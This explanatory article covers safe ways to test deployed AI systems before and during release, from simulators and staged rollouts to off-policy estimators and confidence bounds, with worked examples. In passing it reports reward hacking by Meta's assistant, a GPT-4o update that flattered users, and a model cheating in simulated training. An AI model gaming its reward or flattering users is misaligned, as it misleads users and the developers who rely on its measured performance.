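# Offline simulation and live experiments in the safe training of deployed AI systems

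## What a failure costs in simulation and in live use

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes the actions that scored well more frequent. In a board game or a physics simulator, errors waste computing time and do little other harm. Companies now apply the same method to search engines, recommender systems (programs that choose which articles, films or goods to show a person), chat assistants and coding agents. These products are in daily use, so the trials involve people. A developer can test a new version in a simulator, against records of past use, or on real users. These tests differ in what they can reveal and in who bears the consequences of a mistake.

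### A chat assistant with a feedback button

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the language model behind Meta's chat assistant on the hearts that users can leave on its replies. The conversation so far is the situation, and the reply is the action. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the assistant draws one. The *reward* is 1 if the user leaves a heart and 0 if not. The quality of a policy π is its average reward over the situations users bring to it, v(π) = E[r]. In *Toward Predicting the Outcome of an A/B Experiment for Search Relevance*, Li, Kim and Zitouni (2015) describe a search engine in the same terms, with a query as the situation, a page of results as the action and a click as one possible reward.

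Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart, so Han and colleagues first trained a second model on a million past replies to predict the probability of a heart, then used that prediction as the reward. The reward was therefore an estimate of hearts, which are themselves an indirect measure of a good reply. When training optimized the prediction too strongly, the assistant produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means that the system raises the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage.

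A system that only repeats whatever has worked best so far will never find anything better. *Exploration* means taking actions that may not be the best in order to learn their effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of open questions in the field, warns that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger. One of them, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. A chat assistant explores a little whenever it samples one of many possible replies. It explores far more when its developer releases a new version to users. A bad strategy followed consistently can do more harm than scattered random errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 failed in this way, consistently flattering users until the company withdrew it.

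Developers name versions by their role. The *baseline policy* is the version now in use, which they compare a new one against. The *target policy* is the new version whose effect they want to estimate before release. The *logging policy* is the version that was running when the company recorded its past data. It is often the baseline, though old logs may come from earlier versions.

### The order of exposure

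A failure in simulation affects no real customers. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank against *simulated users*, language models that play a customer with a goal and a manner of speaking. When the agent calls a tool, for example to reissue a bank card, a mock layer intercepts the call and returns an invented but consistent result, so no card is sent. A batch of 100 such conversations took under ten minutes on average. The developer can discard a bad batch, reset the simulator and start again. Failures are harmless only because the simulator is isolated. The Nubank method allows live connections to read-only services such as document search, but not to anything that could change a customer's account.

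Analysing logged data from real users exposes nobody to the new version. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a well-known preliminary step that detects poor policies before they lose money or break the system. But a log records only how users reacted to the logging policy's replies, not how they would have reacted to different replies from the target policy. Off-policy estimators recover part of this missing information by reweighting the recorded rewards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets out another method, *deployment simulation*, in which developers have an unreleased model continue real past conversations and examine its replies.

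In shadow running, the target policy writes replies to live messages, which the company records but doesn't show to users, who get the baseline's replies instead. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk features in clinical and research software, because it brings in types of questions that no test author anticipated. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, report that shadow running revealed 40% of upgrade regressions invisible to sandbox tests alone. Their system was a robot arm in a physics simulator, so even its "live" stage was simulated, and the figure may not carry over to a chat product. Shadow running is also limited in conversation because users can't leave a heart on replies they never see, and their next messages respond to what the baseline wrote.

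A failure in simulation reaches no users. Developers therefore need an *entry threshold*, the evidence required before any real user receives a new version. A version that meets it goes into an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly gives each user one of two versions, so that a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. Han and colleagues tested three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. With hearts on 0.1% of replies, a million replies yield only about a thousand hearts, so even a small test needs many users.

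A *staged rollout* then releases the version to a growing share of users, with a check before each increase. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) gives LinkedIn's steps as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The early steps limit damage but give imprecise comparisons between versions. When a share q of users has the new version, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), so it is about 25 times larger at 1% than at 50%. At full release, no users remain on the old version for comparison.

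Teams can merge or skip steps. *CARE* (2026), an account of customer-service agents in production, describes a simulation test, then an inspection of the frozen transcripts, and then use on a share of live traffic. The inspection covers every decision in a conversation, because a conversation can reach the right outcome and still contain a bad reply.

### Expected harm

A simple product captures most of the difference in cost between these steps:

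expected harm = users per day × share exposed × days until stopped × failure rate per user-day × severity

Suppose an assistant has 100 million daily users, and a new version fails in 1 of every 10,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using the product on one day. A three-day test on 1% of users would cover 3 million user-days, and failures would affect 300 of them. Releasing the new version to everyone for three days would cover 300 million user-days and affect 30,000. Simulation and shadow running expose no users to the new version, so they cause no direct harm.

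The developer chooses what share of users receives a change but can only guess how many days a fault will last before it is stopped. Going by the dates in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three faults in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted 34, 15 and 4 days in the spring of 2026. The 15-day fault was a bug that had passed code review, automated tests and use by staff. The 4-day fault was released after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. In the hypothetical assistant, a fault that reached all users for 34 days would produce 340,000 affected user-days.

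The share of traffic exposed to a failure does not always stay at the level the developer set. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 with 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 misrouted more traffic, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests to that model. The company's ordinary checks, which include benchmarks and a first release to small "canary" groups, did not catch it. Counting users instead of requests gives a much higher figure, since about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

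A failure that reaches a smaller share of users also lasts longer, because it takes longer to notice. Suppose that users of the invented assistant report one failure in a thousand, about as often as Meta's users leave hearts. The 1% test produces 100 failures a day, so it yields an average of one report every ten days and has about a 74% chance of yielding none in three days. Full release yields ten reports a day. A small test limits the harm, but it protects the next group of users only if the developer looks for failures without waiting for user reports, for instance by having people read a sample of the replies.

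Xu and colleagues point out that LinkedIn could not detect a 1% drop in revenue from a change tested at 10% exposure, even over two weeks, but could detect it in two days at 50%. The two-week test loses as much revenue as 1.4 days of full exposure (0.10 × 14), compared with 1.0 day for the two-day test (0.50 × 2), so the test that looks more cautious loses more revenue and still misses the drop.

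Severity is the hardest factor to quantify. Withdrawing a version stops new failures, but it does not take back advice that a user has already followed or restore a file that an agent has deleted. Multiplying the factors also treats one ruinous failure as equal to many trivial ones. For this reason, LinkedIn's risk measure multiplies the size of the effect by the share of users the change touches and by the share exposed, but sets a minimum for each share. A very bad change therefore remains too risky even when it would reach almost nobody.

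### False assurance from a simulator

A simulator does no direct harm, but it still carries risk because developers act on its results. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant trusts the simulator enough to drop the 1% test and release to everyone. With the test, a failure of this kind leads to 300 affected user-days. Without it, the expected number is 30,000 multiplied by the chance that the simulator misses the failure. Dropping the test therefore reduces expected harm only if the simulator catches more than 99 in 100 such failures. This assumes that the developer needs three days to notice and stop a failure that gets through, with or without the test.

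Few simulators of human conversation can support that much confidence. At Nubank, 89% of real conversations contained at most 50 words from the customer, compared with 22% of simulated ones. A fault that appears only when a customer writes a few curt words will be rarer in such a simulator than in live use. Alcobaça and colleagues also list backend behaviour, delays, persistent state and side effects among the things that mock tools leave untested. They use simulation to choose which versions to put through a live A/B test and use the live test to settle the remaining questions, which avoids the bad exchange.

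In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding model Composer, report that the main difficulty in simulation is the programmer who directs the model, since the computer it works on is much easier to simulate. They add that a model that cheats in simulated training just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object. This is a fair argument for live evidence in coding, where bad work tends to break something. It is weaker for a chat assistant, because users may enjoy a reply that does them no good and rate it highly.

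Simulation is still useful because it can catch faults before they reach customers. The Nubank screen caught failed tool calls and a server set-up that lacked a component for reading them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly proposes learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world, where some exploration will probably always be necessary.

### What a clean test proves

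If a new version passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) took this *rule of three* from the statistician Hanley and presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 5% level, solves (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the solution is close to 3/n. The approximation is good above about 30 trials, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact figure is 14%.

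For the invented assistant the rule gives these bounds:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Affected user-days per day still possible at full release |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

Nubank ran 250 simulated conversations for each version of its card-delivery agent when it compared the simulator with real traffic. That is enough to find common faults, but it would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations about 97.5% of the time. Showing that the fault rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a fault, or about 50 hours of simulation at Nubank's speed if the batches run one after another. The last row corresponds to the three-day test on 1% of users.

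The rule holds only for independent trials. A thousand prompts from one template, or three days of the same person's use, carry less information than the same number of independent trials would. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore advises them to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. A bound from a simulator applies to the failure rate in that simulator, and it may not hold for real users if they behave differently.

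Scale remains a problem even when test queries match live use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model misbehaves, even if it is tiny, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. They then convert p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a line fitted to the top ten gives a forecast for a much larger set. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test and live queries come from the same distribution, and because each line is fitted to only ten points, the forecast can change depending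 on which queries are in the test.

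## Estimating a new policy's effect from logged data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data that a company recorded under one policy, the logging policy, to estimate the average reward users would have given over the same period if another policy, the target policy, had chosen the actions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertisements on Bing's search pages, notes that this counterfactual estimate assumes people do not change their behaviour in response to the new policy. Users who see many irrelevant advertisements learn to ignore them, and advertisers adjust their bids, but a log recorded under the old policy does not contain these reactions to the new one.

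Suppose that an assistant can respond to a vague request in two ways. It can answer at once (A) or ask a clarifying question first (B). The logging policy chooses at random and picks B 10% of the time, while the target policy would pick B 80% of the time. The log holds 1,000 sessions:

| Action | Sessions | Went well | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
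| A | 900 | 720 (80%) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| B | 100 | 90 (90%) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

The logging policy's value is 810/1,000, or 0.81. The *importance weight* of a session is the target policy's probability of taking the recorded action a in situation x, divided by the logging policy's probability of doing so, w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). A weight of 8 means the target policy would have produced such sessions eight times as often.

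### Four estimators

The *direct method* fits a reward model r̂(x,a) to the log, which predicts the reward of any action in any situation. It then averages the predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

v̂(DM) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ,a)

The simplest reward model is the success rate of each action, which gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88. This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many logs, only if the model's errors average out over the target policy's actions. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that engineers fit the model without reference to the target policy, so it may be most accurate where errors would least affect the estimate. The model that predicted hearts for Meta's assistant was a reward model of this kind, and it became misleading once training favoured the replies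 it overrated.

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) needs no reward model. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action, and the method weights each recorded reward by w:

v̂(IPS) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

The 720 good A sessions contribute 720 × 0.22 = 160 and the 90 good B sessions contribute 90 × 8 = 720, so the estimate is 880/1,000 = 0.88. The method works because the logging probability cancels: an action appears in the log with probability π₀ and receives a weight of π/π₀, so on average it counts in proportion to π. IPS is unbiased if the logging probabilities are correct, nothing outside the record influenced both the action and the reward, and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Errors in estimated logging probabilities introduce bias, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval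 using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes.

IPS is sensitive to luck in how often each action came up. About one log in fifty would contain 120 or more B sessions. With exactly 120 and the same success rates, IPS would give 1.02, an impossible success rate of 102%. *Self-normalised* IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions:

v̂(SNIPS) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

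It gives 0.883 in the unlucky log and 0.88 in the original log, where the weights happen to add up to 1,000. It is slightly biased in any finite log, but the bias approaches zero as the log grows.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights only to correct the reward model's errors:

v̂(DR) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

If the reward model wrongly predicts 0.7 for B, the direct method gives 0.72. The 100 B sessions produced 20 more successes than the model predicted, each weighted by 8, so the doubly robust correction adds 160/1,000 = 0.16 and brings the estimate back to 0.88. If the reward model is right but the engineers wrongly believe that the logging policy chose B 20% of the time, IPS falls to 0.54, while the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.88 because there are no prediction errors to correct. If both mistakes occur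 together, the doubly robust estimate is 0.80.

Dudík and colleagues proved that, in general, the bias is the average of the reward model's error multiplied by the relative error in the logging probability, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small. For B the errors are −0.2 and 0.5, and B makes up 0.8 of the target policy's choices, so the bias is −0.08. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for this protection to hold, neither the target policy nor the reward model may depend on the sessions used for the estimate. A team that trains a policy on a log should therefore set aside part of the log to evaluate it.

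### How precise the estimates are

All four estimators give 0.88 in the example, but they are not equally precise. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted sessions that would contain as much information as the weighted log:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the 1,000 sessions, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.049 + 100 × 64), or about 155. The 900 A sessions add little because the target policy would rarely choose A.

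The standard error of plain IPS is 0.071, so its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.02. That interval includes the logging policy's 0.81, so the developer can't tell whether the new version is better. Self-normalising reduces the standard error to 0.024 and narrows the interval to 0.83–0.93. The doubly robust estimator, with a reward model of 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, does equally well. Plain IPS is worse because its estimate depends on the number of B sessions as well as on how well they went.

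A release decision depends on the difference between two versions. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) estimates this difference directly by weighting each reward by the difference between the two policies' probabilities, so errors that affect both versions partly cancel. In the example, this gives a gain of 0.07 with a standard error of 0.070, which is hardly an improvement. Jeunen and Ustimenko also subtract a constant from every reward, which reduces the noise without changing the expected result. With the best constant, about 0.89, the standard error falls to 0.023 and the interval for the gain excludes zero.

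The estimators disagree more on real logs, which contain many situations and actions. In tests on nine public datasets, Dudík and colleagues found that the doubly robust method was unbiased and less variable than IPS, and they expected it to become common practice. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, cautions that its practical gains "are not guaranteed" and instead combines several estimators, with weights that depend on their variances and on how correlated their errors are. In one campaign of the online shop ZOZOTOWN, the combined interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's. Including the direct method can make the combined estimate worse, because in a large log it gives a narrow interval around a biased value.

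*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) still lists high variance, miscalibrated intervals and conclusions that depend on the choice of estimator as known limits of the field. A developer can therefore mislead readers by reporting only the most favourable of four estimates, even if all four were calculated correctly.

### Actions missing from the log

Weighting cannot recover the reward of an action that the logging policy never took. It therefore requires *overlap*, or common support, which means that the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy might take. Suppose the target policy replaces A with a new response, C, and uses it 20% of the time. The B sessions still contribute 0.72, but C contributes nothing because it is not in the log. IPS therefore gives 0.72, as if C always failed, and self-normalised IPS gives 0.90, as if C were as good as B. The true value could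 be anywhere between 0.72 and 0.92. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.8 instead of about 1. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes this as a general restriction on standard estimators, which can assess new policies only on actions that the logging policy has explored sufficiently.

Deterministic logging causes the same failure in a less obvious way. Suppose the assistant had given B to all 100 phone users and A to all 900 desktop users. The totals would look the same, and an engineer might still divide by probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. But the probability of B was 1 on phones and 0 on desktops, so the log has no sessions with B on a desktop. The correct probabilities show that the recorded sessions cover only 26% of what the target policy would do, so its value could lie anywhere from 0.22 to 0.96.

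Hidden causes can reverse a conclusion even when both actions are common. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a study of kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%. But surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mainly to patients with small stones, who tend to recover with either treatment.

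The same could happen with the assistant if support staff, not a random draw, had chosen between A and B. Suppose that half the requests were easy and half hard, and that staff mostly used B for easy ones:

| Request | A went well | B went well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 395 of 410 (96%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| Hard | 325 of 490 (66%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The totals are still 720 of 900 and 90 of 100, so an estimate that ignores difficulty is still 0.88. But the target policy would also use B for hard requests, and its true value is 0.74, below the 0.81 of the version it would replace. If the log records difficulty, engineers can compute separate probabilities for easy and hard requests and get 0.74. Each of the ten hard B sessions then has a weight of 40, which reduces the effective sample size to about 56.

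If the log does not record difficulty, more sessions won't help. Taufiq (2025) notes in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that such effects can be impossible to identify even with infinite data. Randomised logging avoids the problem because a random draw is independent of every cause, recorded or not.

### Clipping large weights

Engineers often limit the largest weights so that a few sessions cannot dominate the result. This lowers the variance but adds bias, because it reduces the influence of the actions that the target policy would take more often. In the example, limiting the B weight has these effects:

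| Largest weight allowed | IPS estimate | Standard error | Self-normalised estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (8) | 0.880 | 0.071 | 0.880 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.053 | 0.875 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.035 | 0.867 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.017 | 0.850 | 0.017 |

Plain IPS with a limit of 2 looks the most precise but has by far the largest error. Self-normalising hides most of the error from clipping, because the clipped weights still describe a possible policy, though a different one. With a limit of 4, the self-normalised estimate is the value of a policy that uses B two-thirds of the time. Clipping works better when the large weights apply to a small part of the target policy's behaviour, but here they apply to 80% of it.

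Bottou and colleagues set weights above a limit to zero, then bound the resulting bias by computing how much reward the discarded part could have held. If they discarded B, the A sessions would contribute 0.16 and the missing 80% could add anything from 0 to 0.80, so the estimate would be a range from 0.16 to 0.96, before allowing for sampling error. They report this range separately from the sampling error because more data of the same kind would reduce only the sampling error. Narrowing the range requires changing what the system explores.

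Another approach is to weight something that varies less than the action. An advertising system computes internal scores, but users see only the resulting list of advertisements, and many different scores lead to the same list. Bottou and colleagues obtained much narrower ranges from the same data when they compared the probabilities of the lists instead of the scores. Taufiq weights the outcomes themselves. In the example, success would be 0.88/0.81 = 1.09 times as common under the target policy and failure 0.12/0.19 = 0.63 times as common, so no weight exceeds 1.09. But these ratios depend on the target policy's success rate, which is the quantity being estimated. In practice they have to be estimated from the log, and errors in those estimates bring back part of the uncertainty.

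### Long interactions

When a session contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the assistant chose between A and B at every turn, with the same probabilities each time, the effective sample size of 1,000 sessions would fall from 155 for one turn to about 24 for two and 4 for three. At four turns, the target policy would choose B every time in 41% of sessions. The logging policy would do so in only one session in 10,000, so the 1,000 logged sessions would probably include none.

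The same problem arises after more steps when the policies differ much less. If the target policy is 1.2 times as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, the weight after 50 steps is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If the ratio is 0.8, the weight is about 0.00001. A few sessions then determine almost the whole estimate.

Jiang and Li describe two ways to reduce the damage. A reward at turn 3 cannot depend on a choice at turn 4, so an estimator can weight each reward by the ratios up to that turn only. They also extend the doubly robust correction to sequences. Starting from the last turn and working backwards, the estimator computes

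Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ))

where sₜ is the state of the conversation at turn t, V̂ the predicted total reward from there on, and Q̂ the same prediction for the action actually taken. (The formula omits discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) The estimate remains unbiased if the logging probabilities are correct, and good predictions make it much less variable. Even perfect predictions leave a large variance if users respond unpredictably. Jiang and Li also derived a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator that makes no simplifying assumptions about the process, and theirs reaches this limit in some cases. A better formula alone therefore cannot solve the problem of long interactions.

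### The cost of a useful log

Good logs come from random choices that a company has already made for real users. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used ten days of data from Yahoo's front page in November 2009. For some visitors, the site picked the featured article at random from about 20 candidates, which produced about 40 million events. Their method, *replay*, compares the article shown in each event with the one the target policy would have chosen. It keeps the event if they match and discards it if they don't. For a fixed target policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation, replay is self-normalised IPS, because all the events it keeps have the same weight.

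The click rates from replay closely matched those on live traffic. But with 20 articles to choose from, replay keeps only about one event in 20, or 2 million of the 40 million. The researchers acknowledged that in riskier applications, fully random choices might be too much to ask of users. Replay can evaluate a policy that keeps learning as it runs, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization (2015)* adapts it to use more of the data, though this introduces a small bias.

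Bottou and colleagues used a less disruptive form of randomisation, multiplying the threshold score for prominent advertisements by a random factor that was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Over five weeks they recorded 22 million search pages and used them to predict the effect of lowering the threshold by 18%. They also applied the lower threshold to a separate random set of page views, and the measurements closely matched the predictions. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The predictions became much less certain for thresholds outside the range they had explored.

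Safe offline evaluation therefore depends on earlier live exploration. The 1,000-session log is informative about B only because 100 people received B. Its effective sample size of 155 makes it about as informative as a live trial of the target policy on 155 sessions, in which about 124 people would have received B. If the company evaluates only one policy, using the log therefore exposes only slightly fewer people to B than a live trial would. The log's advantage is that the company can reuse it to assess many target policies, including some that nobody had thought of when the company collected the data.

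*Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (Jeunen, 2026) shows that the usual comparison of averages in an A/B test is mathematically identical to IPS with the best constant subtracted, if the "action" is the version each user receives. In an even split, each version has a probability of one half, so no weight exceeds 2 in size. An A/B test is precise because it explores the new version heavily, which also exposes more people to it.

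Companies can sometimes avoid deliberate randomisation. In a search-engine study, Li and colleagues pooled logs from many versions of a ranking system over time. The same query had produced different result pages across versions, even if each version was deterministic, so they used the frequency of each page as its logging probability. This "natural exploration" places no extra burden on users. It is weaker evidence than a random draw because users and their needs also change between versions. Li and colleagues note that queries common six months earlier may no longer be popular.

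Neither approach works for actions that are too dangerous to try. A company should not give harmful medical advice to a random 1% of patients to obtain overlap. Because developers deliberately avoid the worst failures, the log has no data on them, and developers need other evidence.

### Whole replies from language models

A language model's action is an entire reply, written in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even a one-turn conversation behaves like a long interaction. If the target model is 1.02 times as likely as the logging model to produce each token, the weight is about 7 for a reply of 100 tokens and about 20,000 for one of 500. Taking the geometric mean over the tokens gives 1.02 in both cases, which keeps the weights small but no longer corrects for the difference between the models. *VESPO* (2026),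 a paper on training language models with data from other policies, identifies this as a length-dependent bias.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested the estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, with five language-model policies. One policy was a clone of the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log. The actual effective sample size was 26%, because the recomputed probabilities of the recorded replies were unreliable. For the policies in general, plain weighting left an effective sample size below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance.

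The effective sample size had improved without any new information about the target policy. It measures how evenly the weights are spread over the recorded replies and does not account for replies missing from the logs. Landesberg and Narayan therefore measured *coverage*, the share of logged replies that fall inside a region containing 90% of the target policy's own replies. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, coverage was 19% to 49%. They advise against relying on logs alone when coverage is below 70%.

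The standard error of a weighted estimate also has a proven lower limit. If a region holds a share α of the target policy's behaviour and a share β of the log, the standard error is at least σα/√(βn), where σ is the spread of rewards within the region and n is the number of logged sessions. For B in the 1,000-session example, the limit is 0.3 × 0.8/√100 = 0.024. The self-normalised and doubly robust estimators already reach it, so adjusting the weights further could reduce the standard error only by adding bias. With free text, β shrinks exponentially as replies get longer.

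One response is to evaluate a smaller decision than the exact wording of a reply. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats only the coach's choice of tool and style as the action. There are few combinations, so the same ones recur in the log and the weights stay manageable. The paper evaluates each turn separately and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term effects. The method can help a developer choose a style, but it would not detect that a new model gives worse advice in the same style.

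Because developers can easily generate text, another approach is to have the target model write new replies to old prompts, as deployment simulation also does, and have a second language model, the judge, score them. Landesberg and Narayan calibrate the judge's scores against a small set of more trusted ratings. On average, the calibrated scores ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly. The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, so the test shows agreement with a stronger model, not with users. Calibration failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose scores were 0.31 too high, but a check using a few trusted ratings revealed the error.

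*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) keeps the doubly robust structure but replaces the probability ratios. The method converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then weights the old replies, which people have rated, so that as a group they lie as close as possible to the target model's new replies. The final estimate is the judge's average score for the new replies plus the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old ones. The method works without token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and in the paper's simulations it had the smallest error as the two policies became more different. It assumes that replies with similar meanings need similar corrections. Two medical answers that differ in a single digit of a dose may be almost identical by this measure but need different corrections.

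For agents that browse websites or run code, the target model's actions also change what it sees next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses logged runs to train a *world model*, which predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The agent then interacts with the world model until the task ends. This method ranked agents more accurately than the older estimators, although errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

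A world model is a simulator built from logs. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation (2010)* rejected such simulators for news recommendation because modelling introduces bias, and proposed replay instead. Replay uses only the logged events where the new policy makes the recorded choice, which was practical with 20 articles to choose from. With free text, the target model will almost never repeat a long recorded reply word for word, so developers have returned to simulation and have to measure its bias.

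## Statistical guarantees for release and for exploration

An estimate from logged data can be too high by chance, so a developer who releases every version whose estimate beats the baseline will release some that are worse. A *release test* limits the probability of this mistake. An *exploration limit* caps how much reward the system may give up to try new actions while it learns from live users.

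### A lower bound as the entry threshold

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed using the log to compute a lower confidence bound on the target policy's value. A 95% lower bound falls below the true value for at least 95% of the logs the company might have recorded. The developer releases the new version only if this bound exceeds the baseline's value.

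The simplest formula is Hoeffding's inequality:

v(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here b is the largest possible weighted reward and δ is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for a 95% bound. In the 1,000-session example the estimate is 0.88 and no weight exceeds 8, so the formula subtracts 8 × √(3.0/2,000), or 0.31. The bound is 0.57, far below the baseline's 0.81, and the new version fails. Other formulas give different answers from the same log:

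| Method | Lower bound from 1,000 sessions | Sessions needed to clear 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.57 | 20,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.62 | 9,400 |
| Normal approximation, plain IPS | 0.76 | 2,800 |
| Normal approximation, self-normalised IPS | 0.84 | 320 |

Hoeffding's formula uses only the largest possible weight. The empirical Bernstein formula also uses the variance in the log, which helps when most weights are well below the maximum. Both hold for a log of any size. The normal approximation assumes that the average across sessions follows a bell curve, an assumption that becomes accurate only as the log grows.

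The last column assumes that the estimate stays at 0.88 and that 0.81 is known exactly. But the estimate from a new log would fall below 0.88 about half the time, so the new version would have only an even chance of passing with 2,800 sessions and would need about 6,300 for an 80% chance.

Only the self-normalised estimate passes with 1,000 sessions, and that result depends on just 100 B sessions. The developer must choose the method before seeing the results, because the 95% guarantee does not hold if they pick whichever method passes.

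In long interactions, the largest possible weight can be so large that the exact formulas are useless. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with mountain car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way up a hill. In 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps, the average weighted reward was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316. But the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion, so Hoeffding's formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

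Their solution is to cap each weighted reward at a threshold, about 100 in this case, before applying a version of the empirical Bernstein formula. This raised the bound to 0.154. They choose the threshold using one-twentieth of the log and compute the bound on the rest. Capping biases the estimate downwards, but the lower bound remains valid because a number below the capped average is also below the true average. Actions missing from the log also bias the estimate downwards, since they count as earning nothing.

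Both protections disappear if the logged scores measure harm instead of success, because capping and missing actions would make the new version look less harmful than it is. A developer who wants to limit harm should therefore give a reward of 1 to each session without harm, so that missing information counts against release.

Thomas and colleagues also tested a policy for choosing advertisements, in a simulator fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. The lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.077 with 2 million recorded visitors, barely above the existing policy's rate, and 0.0803 with 5 million. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect a log of this size within weeks, but a small company might never collect one.

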